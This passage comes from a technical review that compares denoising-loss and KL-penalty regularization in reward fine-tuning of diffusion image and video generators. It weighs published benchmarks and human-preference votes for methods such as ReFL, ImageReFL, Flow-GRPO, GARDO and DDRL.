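| Dataset filtering | Yes | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | No | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward-weighted loss | Yes | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, three rounds | No | 21.0% | 26.2% |

RAFT repeatedly generates images and trains on the ones with the highest scores. Dataset filtering also trains on high-scoring images, but it adds real images, along with low-scoring images whose captions begin with "Weird image".

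ReFL's advantage on real users' prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points for the 466 user prompts and 5.3 for the 90 benchmark prompts. The benchmark result is therefore much less certain by itself.

Xu and colleagues say that they included the denoising loss to avoid rapid overfitting, but they credit it jointly with the small weight on the reward, and neither the main paper nor its appendices report a run without the denoising loss. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) later adopted the same combined loss and gave the same reason.

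The results for the other methods don't isolate the term's effect either. RAFT's decline over three rounds fits the idea that a model needs real images to stay realistic. But the reward-weighted method had real images and lost to the original model, while one round of RAFT without them roughly tied with it on real users' prompts. Xu and colleagues blame the weight the reward-weighted method still gives to poor images. Their version of that method may also have been weaker than Lee and colleagues' version. It used 20,000 anchor images instead of 625,000, and its generated images came from real users' prompts, which are harder than the simple prompts Lee and colleagues used.

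In a second human test, reported in the appendix, ReFL's win rate on real users' prompts depended on the reward used for training: 52.9% with HPS, 56.9% with PickScore and 58.4% with ImageReward. The test also included a method in which the original model makes 64 images and ImageReward selects the best. This won 73.3% of comparisons with a single image from the original model. It takes far more computation per finished picture, but the result shows that ReFL captured only part of the improvement available from the same generator and reward.

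The ReFL runs were also short, with only about 300 pairs of updates (one pass through 20,000 examples at the published batch size of 64). The average ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 0.61. A human evaluation at that point is weak evidence of whether the denoising loss would still protect the images after much longer training.

### ReFL and other methods after longer training

Zhang and colleagues trained ReFL for longer when they compared it with their own method. They re-implemented four earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 2 and trained them all on the same 1.5 million prompts from real users. Each ran until its reward stopped rising, except RAFT, which diverged. Their published settings include batches of pretraining images for every method except DRaFT. The scores below are for held-out prompts from the same source, and the last column ranks the methods by human preference.

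| Method | Denoising loss on real images | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Their policy gradient | Yes | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted loss | Yes | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | No | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | Yes | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL reached by far the highest ImageReward score, yet people ranked it fourth. Its pictures were overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise. DRaFT, which trained without real images, had the same fault, but people still ranked it above ReFL. ReFL's denoising loss therefore didn't prevent the kind of fault it should discourage.

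The denoising term may still have helped, since ReFL might have deteriorated sooner without it. Its weight may also have been wrong for such a long run. Zhang and colleagues kept the published reward coefficient of 0.001, whose effect under AdamW depends on how the two updates share the optimizer. Their explanation is that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward model's gradients directly. A policy gradient method uses only the score, which makes small weaknesses in the reward model harder to find.

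The reward-weighted loss ranked second in this comparison but did worse than the original model in Xu and colleagues' test. The two studies used different base models, anchor data and training lengths, so the same method can do well or poorly depending on the setup.

The aesthetic scores seem to favour the denoising loss more clearly. All four methods that used real images scored above the original model, and DRaFT scored below it. But the team selected the anchor images with an aesthetic predictor from the same source as the evaluation score. Training on images that the predictor rates highly could raise this score even if the loss did nothing to prevent reward hacking.

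For each of 400 prompts, five raters compared the complete method with each alternative, and they preferred its images to the original model's 80.3% of the time. But the method combines a policy gradient, large batches, a tight limit on each update and the denoising loss, and the evaluation did not test these components separately.

In one case from the study, the denoising loss failed to preserve variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the skin tones in generated portraits were from an even spread (lower is better). The original model scored 0.567. Training on ImageReward worsened this to 0.659, even though the objective included the denoising loss. Training on ImageReward, object detection and skin-tone variety together improved it to 0.499, while the ImageReward score stayed close to that of the model trained on ImageReward alone (0.701 against 0.783). The denoising loss can at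 best preserve the variety in the images it is computed on, and web images may not be balanced. When developers know which kind of variety they want, rewarding it directly can be more effective.

### How ImageReFL works

Sorokin and colleagues combine the denoising loss with another safeguard, which they call combined generation. The original model runs the early denoising steps, which settle the composition and poses, and the tuned model runs the rest. Switching to the tuned model earlier generally improves the preference scores and reduces variety. The method needs both sets of weights at generation time, which is a burden for large models.

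Combined generation works with any tuned model, including one from plain ReFL. But a ReFL model needs about 30 of the 40 steps to produce its most attractive images, which fits Sorokin and colleagues' suspicion that ReFL makes some of its changes early.

ImageReFL starts most of its training updates from noised photographs to force the improvements into the last steps. The photograph largely fixes the composition, so the model can raise the reward only by what it changes in the remaining steps. At generation time, the tuned model instead receives half-finished images from the original model, and the periodic ReFL updates help it remain compatible with those earlier steps. The tuned model needs only 10 of the 40 steps to match or exceed the quality that a ReFL model reaches with 30.

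### What improves variety in ImageReFL

Sorokin and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, with separate runs for HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In the table, "ReFL, combined" uses the original model for the early steps and a plain ReFL model for the rest.

| Generator and reward | Method | Trained reward | ImageReward | FID | DINO diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.163 | 48.4 | 0.172 |
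| | ReFL, combined | 36.83 | 1.070 | 39.8 | 0.220 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.178 | 39.9 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | ReFL | 23.55 | 0.877 | 47.0 | 0.179 |
| | ReFL, combined | 23.45 | 0.850 | 40.8 | 0.219 |
| | ImageReFL | 23.54 | 0.960 | 37.8 | 0.217 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 45.3 | 0.153 |
| | ReFL, combined | 37.02 | 1.445 | 29.0 | 0.232 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 31.7 | 0.212 |
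| SDXL, PickScore | ReFL | 24.71 | 1.382 | 47.0 | 0.122 |
| | ReFL, combined | 24.45 | 1.357 | 34.8 | 0.217 |
| | ImageReFL | 24.60 | 1.423 | 35.1 | 0.209 |

Compared with plain ReFL, ImageReFL lowers FID and increases variety in every setting, but it scores slightly lower on the reward used for training. A lower reward doesn't necessarily mean worse images. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows HPSv2.1 rising under DRaFT while other scores and visible image quality fall.

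Most of the improvement in FID and variety comes from combined generation, which switches models during sampling. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, it lowers a plain ReFL model's FID from 48.4 to 39.8, as much as the whole ImageReFL method does. Compared with ReFL with combined generation, ImageReFL has a clearly better FID only for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, and a clearly worse one for SDXL with HPSv2.1. The other two differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.5. ImageReFL's variety is never measurably higher, and with SDXL it is lower.

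ImageReFL does less well on both measures than one might expect. The original model handles 30 of ImageReFL's 40 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 35 for SDXL, compared with 10 and 20 for ReFL with combined generation. ImageReFL also trains on photographs from COCO, the dataset that supplies the comparison images for FID. Because the original model handles so many of the steps, its own FID is an important baseline, but the tables don't include it.

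Classifier-free guidance could also explain part of the gap between plain ReFL and the other two methods. Sorokin and colleagues used it with the original model but not with the tuned models, so plain ReFL images had no guidance at any step, while the other methods had it in the early steps. That early guidance may have helped images match their captions. For SDXL with HPSv2.1, CLIPScore was 31.96 with plain ReFL, 33.69 with combined generation and 33.59 with ImageReFL.

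Compared with combined generation alone, ImageReFL mainly improves preference scores. Its ImageReward score is higher by 0.066 to 0.110 across all four settings, well above the reported uncertainty of 0.018, and none of these runs trained on ImageReward. However, Hong and colleagues found that ImageReward misses many structural faults. The denoising loss is only one possible cause of the improvement, because ImageReFL also starts from photographs, trains for 40 passes through the data instead of 20, and switches to the tuned model later.

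Plain ReFL probably lacked the denoising loss, but this isn't certain. Sorokin and colleagues write that they scaled this loss by 0.00001 "for all training setups". If that includes the ReFL baseline, both methods had the term and the comparison can't measure its effect. More likely, the phrase refers only to the different generators and rewards, because the paper also says that standard ReFL used only the prompts from COCO, which would leave no photographs to denoise.

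### The votes on ImageReFL

The 20 people in the user study compared ImageReFL with one other method at a time. The table shows ImageReFL's win rates against plain ReFL.

| Question | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2.1 | SDXL, PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More diverse | 74.0% | 74.1% | 68.5% | 77.3% |
| Closer to the text | 51.8% | 56.5% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| More appealing | 45.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 68.8% |

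People noticed the greater variety in every setting, which supports the DINO measurements. The study also covered ReFL with AIG, another sampling method. If the 4,800 votes were spread evenly over the three questions, four settings and two competitors, each percentage is based on about 200 votes, with a margin of error of at least seven percentage points, so 45.9% and 51.8% are both compatible with a tie. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, people found plain ReFL's images about as appealing as ImageReFL's, so the main fault of that ReFL model was its lack of variety.

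The voters didn't compare ImageReFL with ReFL when both used combined generation, so the votes don't show whether people value what the training method adds. Sorokin and colleagues also didn't report an ImageReFL run that removed only the denoising loss. The version that overfitted severely lacked both the denoising loss and the periodic ReFL updates, so either addition could be responsible for the improvement. The missing run would take little compute, since training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took them about nine hours on a single A100 GPU, and they have released their code.

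## What KL penalties alone have achieved in image generators

The two image ablations of the denoising loss compared it with training without regularization. A KL penalty is a stronger baseline. It needs no anchor data, and several groups report that it keeps images near their original quality while the reward rises. They disagree about how much it limits learning and whether it still preserves quality once the reward is high.

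### Early tests

DPOK, published in 2023, combined a policy gradient with a KL penalty. According to *PRDP*, it gave promising results on about 200 prompts, but DDPO, which has no KL penalty, performed better and stayed stable on about 400 prompts. These early results therefore showed no obvious advantage from the penalty.

PRDP builds the penalty into a prediction task. The model generates two images, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt, and training adjusts the weights towards

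$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\bar x^a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^a)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\bar x^b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^b)} = \frac{r(x^a) - r(x^b)}{\beta}$$

where $\bar x$ is the whole denoising path that ends in image $x$. A model that satisfies this for every pair has reached the optimum of the reward with a KL penalty on the path. With a large $\beta$ the right-hand side is small, so the model has to depart only slightly from the reference model.

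In the test on 45 animal names, where DDPO made similar images for every prompt, PRDP with $\beta = 10$ raised the aesthetic score and still drew the right animals. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, since DDPO uses a policy gradient and PRDP uses a regression on pairs. A second comparison in *PRDP* isolates the penalty by changing only $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, PRDP ignored the prompts as DDPO had, and it reached an even higher aesthetic score. Scores from HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used in training, improved as $\beta$ increased.

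This shows that a strong penalty can stop a generator from ignoring its prompts. It doesn't show that the penalty beats stopping early, because the comparison is between finished runs, not runs with the same aesthetic score. A strong penalty also contributed little to PRDP's main results, which used a $\beta$ of 0.00003 or less on HPSv2, PickScore and a combination of rewards. The $\beta$ for the aesthetic score was over 300,000 times larger, and although that score varies more than HPSv2, the difference is far too small to offset this.

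### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Flow-GRPO (2025) provided better evidence. It tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Training raised the model's score from 0.63 to about 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty. On DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, the images' DeQA quality rating fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 without the penalty, but only to 4.0 with it. Training on text rendering also gave nearly equal accuracy with and without the penalty, and better image quality with it.

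The penalized runs needed more training to reach the same reward. Flow-GRPO concludes that a suitable penalty slows training without lowering the final reward, and that it does more than stopping early would. Hong and colleagues found that DeQA misses many structural faults, so its stable rating is better evidence against noise and blur than against malformed bodies.

### GARDO's case against a fixed reference model

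*GARDO* presents the extra training time as a serious fault of the ordinary KL penalty. The reference model is usually worse than the model developers want, and the penalty keeps pulling the tuned model towards it. As the tuned model improves, its divergence from the reference grows, and the penalty can dominate the reward.

The experiments use the same generator as Flow-GRPO and a similar training setup. The table gives results after equal numbers of updates. HPSv3 is a newer human preference model, and the diversity figures are computed with DINO. "Selective KL" is GARDO without its diversity bonus.

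| Training task | Method | Score on training task | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original model | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text, 600 updates | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
| | Ordinary KL | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| | Selective KL | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| | Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
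| GenEval, 2,000 updates | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| | Ordinary KL | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| | Selective KL | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| | Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept all three quality measures near or above the original model's. But with it, the model improved only 58% as much on GenEval as it did without a penalty, and 82% as much in text accuracy. Some of the better image quality may be because the model had changed less.

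*GARDO* uses a counting task to test whether the penalty also prevents the model from learning things the reference model can't do. Training used prompts for one to nine objects, and evaluation used prompts for ten or eleven, which the original model got right 1% of the time.

| Method | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
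| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited what the model learned. The weaker one lowered accuracy on the training range but made almost no difference for ten and eleven objects. On this task, then, a weak reference model limits learning mainly when the penalty is too strong.

### Penalizing fewer images and moving the reference

GARDO's remedy has three parts. The first is the selective penalty on images with uncertain rewards. To measure the uncertainty for an image $x$, the method computes

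$$U(x) = w_{\text{train}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aes}}(x) + w_{\text{IR}}(x)\big)$$

where each $w$ is the fraction of other images in the batch that $x$ beats under one reward model. The first is the training reward, and the other two are an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on each of the others has a $U$ of 0.75, which suggests that it earned its score in an undesirable way. If average uncertainty rises or falls beyond its recent range, the method penalizes slightly more or fewer images.

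The second part replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. The third part multiplies an image's advantage, if it is positive, by the image's DINO distance from the most similar image in its group. Negative advantages are left unchanged so that bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

Selective KL almost matches the score of training without a penalty after the same number of updates. On GenEval, it raised HPSv3 by 1.70 and diversity by 4.07, but PickScore hardly changed. On text, it raised HPSv3 by 0.90 and PickScore by 0.36. A KL penalty can improve some measures of quality without slowing training if it applies to the right images.

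Full GARDO does better still, but its diversity scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The diversity bonus and the evaluation both use DINOv3, so the model was trained on something close to the measure used to test it. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor aren't independent tests either, because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalize. HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer tests.

Moving the reference also means that the penalty limits only how far the model moves after each reset, not its total distance from the original model. A run of 2,000 updates has at least about 20 resets, and if quality declines slightly between them, nothing pulls it back to the starting level. In the longer text run in *GARDO*, accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 updates to 0.96 after 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, but they don't show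 what would happen over a much longer run.

### Does the penalty only delay the damage?

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, dispute that the KL penalty solves reward hacking. They observed that the penalty slows the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it show similar faults at comparable rewards. With GenEval as the reward, the typical faults were simplified or missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

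An idealized calculation explains why this could happen. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every image by $\exp(\eta\, r(x))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $n$ updates from the original distribution $q$, the model is

$$p_n(x) \propto q(x)\exp\big(n\eta\, r(x)\big)$$

This is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/(n\eta)$. Training without a penalty would then pass through the optimum for every penalty strength in turn, and a developer could get the same model as with a penalty by stopping after the right number of updates. With $\eta = 0.01$, 100 updates give the optimum for $\beta = 1$.

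Real training differs from this ideal because a network can't change the probability of each image separately, and because a few rollouts give only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Some updates therefore change the images without raising the reward. A KL penalty discourages these changes because they increase the divergence with no gain in reward to offset it. Any advantage the penalty has over early stopping would have to come from correcting these imperfections, and could vary between training methods.

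The finding from Liang and colleagues is a remark about how the images looked, given without measurements, sample pictures or penalty strengths. It therefore carries less weight than Flow-GRPO's scores, which support the opposite conclusion. The two results may also be compatible, because Liang and colleagues turned off classifier-free guidance for all their experiments. Without it, the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored only 0.20 on GenEval. A penalty that keeps a model close to that starting point has less quality to preserve than one that starts from 0.63.

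*GARDO* comes closer to settling the question with further measurements using DiffusionNFT, a reward fine-tuning method that trains the velocity prediction directly and doesn't need the probabilities of denoising steps.

| Method | Updates | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 11.78 |
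| Ordinary KL | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| Ordinary KL | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 22.59 | 14.57 |

The run with the ordinary KL penalty came within 0.04 of the GenEval score of the run without a penalty, but took three times as many updates. Its HPSv3 score was still higher than the original model's, while the score of the run without a penalty had dropped by 4 points. This is hard to explain if the penalty only delays that drop.

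PickScore fits that explanation much better. In the penalized run, it fell by 0.58 as GenEval rose from 0.72 to 0.90. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 21.83 at a GenEval score of 0.94, almost the same as without the penalty. The same calculation for HPSv3 gives about 9.7, still far above the 5.66 without the penalty. Each extrapolation rests on only two points, but together they suggest that the penalty prevents some kinds of damage and only postpones others.

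In these runs, diversity fell by 10.06 without a penalty, and the ordinary KL penalty prevented only about a fifth of that loss. Even with GARDO, which rewards diversity directly, images remained much less diverse than the original model's.

Liang and colleagues prefer to add a second reward. Training on GenEval and a human preference score together produced fuller scenes and delayed the shortcuts, but these could still take over in a long enough run, so they also recommend stopping early. But with CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval combined, their method reached 0.924 on GenEval after 300 iterations, compared with 0.976 for GenEval alone. *GARDO* likewise reports slower progress on text when the aesthetic score and ImageReward each made up a tenth of the reward.

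### Comparing runs at equal reward

These disagreements depend heavily on how researchers match their runs. Matching by number of updates favours the penalized model on image quality, because that model has usually changed less.

A KL penalty's coefficient alone doesn't determine how much the penalty slows learning. In *GARDO*, an ordinary penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ slowed learning far more than a selective one with $\beta = 0.04$, because the selective penalty applied to few images and its reference model was repeatedly updated.

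A fairer comparison evaluates checkpoints that have reached the same training reward on measures that neither run used. The number of updates each run needed is then a separate result, which reflects computing time. The penalized DiffusionNFT run took 1,200 updates to come close to what the other run achieved in 400.

Comparing final checkpoints can be misleading even when their rewards match. GenEval scores can't exceed 1, and several runs ended near 0.95. A run without a penalty might reach that level early, then lose image quality for the rest of training while its reward barely rises. Flow-GRPO's comparison could therefore overstate the benefit of the penalty. Comparing the first checkpoint at which each run reaches a given reward would avoid this problem, and repeating the comparison at several reward levels would show whether the gap in quality grows or shrinks.

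The strength of each method also needs reasonable tuning, because a badly chosen penalty is easy to beat, as the counting results with $\beta = 0.04$ illustrate. Beating an ordinary KL penalty after equal numbers of updates would therefore be a modest achievement for the denoising loss. GARDO used no anchor data, yet it reached 0.95 on GenEval with DiffusionNFT while raising HPSv3 above the original model's score.

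## Direct trials against KL penalties in video and image generation

Researchers at Stanford, NVIDIA and Tsinghua University developed DDRL, which adds the denoising loss to each policy-gradient update and uses no KL penalty. They compared the denoising loss directly with a KL penalty in video and image experiments that took about a million GPU hours. Another group later compared the two on a different image generator and got more mixed results.

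### The video trial

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* tests the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's generator of physically plausible videos, tuning each version separately on two rewards. The first reward comes from VideoAlign, a vision-language model trained to judge videos, and averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. The second comes from VBench and averages five scores: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetics and imaging quality. Half of the training examples gave the model only text, and half also gave it a starting image.

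The developers compared DDRL with Flow-GRPO, which used a KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty but starts all rollouts for a prompt from the same noise. They used more than 15% of the computing time to tune these two methods, including a search over KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. They chose $\beta = 0.01$ for Flow-GRPO and used the same value for DDRL without a search. They stopped all main runs after 128 updates because the other methods deteriorated badly in longer runs.

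Each tuned model then made videos for 1,044 test prompts. Fifteen researchers compared DDRL's videos with those of one other model at a time, side by side in random order, and could declare a tie. They cast about 9,600 votes, roughly 400 for each of 24 pairings. The margins below are the percentage of comparisons that DDRL won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model, reward and input | Original reward | Flow-GRPO reward | DanceGRPO reward | DDRL reward | Margin over original | Margin over Flow-GRPO | Margin over DanceGRPO |
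| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, VideoAlign, text | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.604 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| 2B, VideoAlign, image | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.254 | 0.177 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| 2B, VBench, text | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.842 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 2B, VBench, image | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.819 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 14B, VideoAlign, text | 0.359 | 0.476 | 0.494 | 0.555 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
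| 14B, VideoAlign, image | 0.058 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.134 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| 14B, VBench, text | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 14B, VBench, image | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.819 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

DDRL won all 24 pairings. With 400 votes, each margin is uncertain by about 7 to 10 points, depending on the number of ties, so more than half of the margins could individually be due to chance. Together they are convincing, because DDRL's average margin over Flow-GRPO is 8.1 points across about 3,200 votes, which would very rarely happen by chance.

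The votes are less clear as evidence about protecting quality, because the smaller model learned almost nothing in the KL run. After 128 updates, its VideoAlign reward for text prompts was still 0.408, unchanged from the start. Voters may have preferred DDRL's videos because DDRL had improved them, rather than because Flow-GRPO had damaged its own. DDRL's margins over the original model and over Flow-GRPO are also hard to reconcile. For text prompts, the original and Flow-GRPO models had the same reward, yet DDRL's margin was 22.9 points over the original and 6.7 over Flow-GRPO. With a starting image, the margins were 4.2 and 13.0 points, respectively. Either the votes are quite noisy or Flow-GRPO changed things that the reward doesn't measure.

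The larger model is a better test because Flow-GRPO did learn there. With VideoAlign and a starting image, Flow-GRPO reached a reward of 0.128 and DDRL reached 0.134. At these nearly equal rewards, DDRL won by 11.6 points. This result is the video trial's best evidence that the denoising loss preserved something the KL penalty did not.

In seven of the eight settings, voters preferred DDRL to DanceGRPO by a smaller margin than they preferred DDRL to the original model. This suggests that 128 updates without a KL penalty improved the videos on balance, even though DanceGRPO is described as a reward-hacking method. Voters did not compare DanceGRPO directly with the original model at this stage.

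### Gains in text, motion and visual quality

The VideoAlign average hides a trade-off. These are its three parts for text prompts:

| Model | Method | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | Original | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 |
| | DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| | DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| 14B | Original | 1.58 | −0.46 | −0.04 |
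| | Flow-GRPO | 1.72 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| | DanceGRPO | 1.47 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| | DDRL | 1.72 | −0.22 | 0.16 |

Training with DanceGRPO improved motion and visual quality the most, but the resulting model followed the text less well than the original model. The same happened when videos were generated from starting images, for both model sizes. In the developers' examples, DanceGRPO's videos are over-coloured and stylized, and some ignore the action in the prompt. The VideoAlign reward of 0.715 therefore overstates how good the videos are, even by VideoAlign's own measure of how well they follow the text.

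DDRL raised all three parts in every setting. The claim in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that no other method did so is true for the 2-billion-parameter model but not for the 14-billion-parameter one, where Flow-GRPO also raised all three, both with and without a starting image. With a starting image, Flow-GRPO's text alignment at 14 billion was higher than DDRL's (1.55 against 1.51).

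The KL run did worse on imaging quality, the part of VBench that covers distortions such as noise and blur. When the models generated video from a starting image, this score fell from 0.69 to 0.67 in the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.65 in the larger one, even though the training reward included it. DDRL raised the score by 0.01 in both models. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the developers' description of Flow-GRPO's videos as blurry.

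### Longer training and a stronger penalty

The developers also trained the smaller model for 256 updates and asked people to compare the resulting videos with the original model's. DDRL won 32% of these comparisons, lost 16% and tied the rest. DanceGRPO and two Flow-GRPO runs, with $\beta$ at 0.001 and 0.01, each won at most 8% and lost between 32% and 84%. If the bars in the published chart follow the order of its legend, Flow-GRPO lost 84% with the weaker KL penalty and 42% with the stronger one.

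All these percentages are even numbers, which suggests only 50 votes per method. Even with so few votes, the other methods' losses are too lopsided to be chance. DDRL's result, however, would be 16 wins and 8 losses, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The votes therefore show that DDRL avoided the collapse of the other runs, but it is uncertain whether it improved on the original model after 256 updates.

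Doubling the training also raised DDRL's reward very little. On VideoAlign, the first 128 updates added 0.196 for text prompts and the next 128 added 0.023. With a starting image, the gains were 0.098 and 0.003. The developers say that the longer training did not reduce preference for DDRL's videos in further votes, but they give no figures. This would also be a weak test of any safeguard, because the reward had nearly stopped rising. After 256 updates, DDRL's reward was only 0.627, well below the 0.715 that DanceGRPO had reached in half the time, so the trial doesn't show how DDRL's videos would look at that reward.

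The developers argue that a stronger KL penalty would not help, mainly because the Flow-GRPO run with $\beta = 0.1$ developed noise textures even though its KL divergence had levelled off. They support this with a curve and some sample frames, but no votes or count of how many videos had the textures.

A tenfold stronger penalty should leave the reward less influence, so it would be odd if the reward alone caused the noise. The sampler may also be a cause. Flow-GRPO generated its training videos in only 10 steps and added random noise at each one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* lists several methods designed partly to reduce the artifacts that such samplers introduce. Repeating the run with 20 steps, as in DDRL, would show whether the penalty or the sampler caused the noise.

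### Other differences between the methods

Exchanging the KL penalty for the denoising loss was only one of several changes between Flow-GRPO and DDRL:

| Method | Sampling steps in training | Steps that receive updates | Guidance in training | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow-GRPO | 10 | 10 | Yes | KL penalty |
| DanceGRPO | 20 | 12 | Avoided where possible | Shared starting noise |
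| DDRL | 20 | 10 | No | Denoising loss |

The test videos took 35 steps. A model trained on 10-step rollouts receives scores for coarser videos than it will make in the test, and it trains on larger steps. That alone could make its output less sharp. Flow-GRPO had one advantage, because the test used classifier-free guidance and only Flow-GRPO consistently trained with it.

Using $\beta = 0.01$ for both methods doesn't make the safeguards equally strong, because Flow-GRPO balances the reward against a KL penalty and DDRL balances it against a denoising loss on a different scale.

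DanceGRPO is much closer than Flow-GRPO to a version of DDRL without the denoising loss, because it uses the same number of sampling steps as DDRL, usually no guidance, and no KL penalty. So DDRL's average margin of 6.2 points over DanceGRPO is the better estimate of what the denoising loss contributed. Estimating the KL penalty's contribution in the same way would require running DDRL's own code with the penalty in place of the denoising loss, and the DDRL paper doesn't report such a run.

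DDRL also had information that the other methods lacked. All three took their prompts from the same collection of videos, but only DDRL trained on the videos themselves, about 2,000 of them in 128 updates. According to the developers, this collection has the same distribution as the test set. The extra training probably changed little, since the original model had already trained on the collection, but a run with the denoising loss and no reward would have measured its effect.

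About half of the fifteen voters were authors of the paper, and the others knew nothing about it. The votes were blind, but someone who has seen one method produce blurry videos and another produce garish ones may recognize each method's videos without labels. Separate results for the outside voters would show whether this affected the vote. NVIDIA also had a stake in the method, since it used DDRL to tune its released Cosmos2.5 models.

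### The image trial

The image trial is a cleaner comparison. The developers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, with a reward based on how many characters of the requested text were wrong. All three methods used largely the same setup, and the developers picked checkpoints with similar text accuracy after around 300 updates. In this trial, DanceGRPO was Flow-GRPO's code without the KL penalty and with shared starting noise. The developers did not use any of the three preference scores in the table as a reward.

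| Method | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward | DDRL's margin in votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO (no KL) | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.837 | 0.80 | 53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO (KL) | 0.845 | 0.313 | 0.855 | 1.03 | 22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 0.865 | 1.14 | – |

DDRL kept all three scores at the original level. The other methods tended to simplify the picture and put a large caption in the middle, where text-recognition software could read it more easily. The KL penalty helped. ImageReward fell by 0.10 with it and by 0.33 without it, and DDRL's margin over the run with the penalty was less than half its margin over the run without it.

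DDRL achieved 92% of the KL run's gain in text accuracy. Stopping the KL run earlier, at DDRL's accuracy, would have saved some quality, but if ImageReward fell in proportion to the gain in accuracy, the fall would have shrunk only from 0.10 to about 0.09. The difference in accuracy could explain the result only if almost all of the loss in quality came at the end of training.

The original model generated the anchor images, so the trial did not test whether real photographs help. It does show that the denoising loss can work without better data. The anchor images were not entirely neutral, though, because the developers used guidance to generate them. The developers also reduced the learning rate to a third of Flow-GRPO's usual value because DDRL was more stable at that rate. It is unclear whether the other methods used the lower rate too.

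### Published KL results with the same text reward

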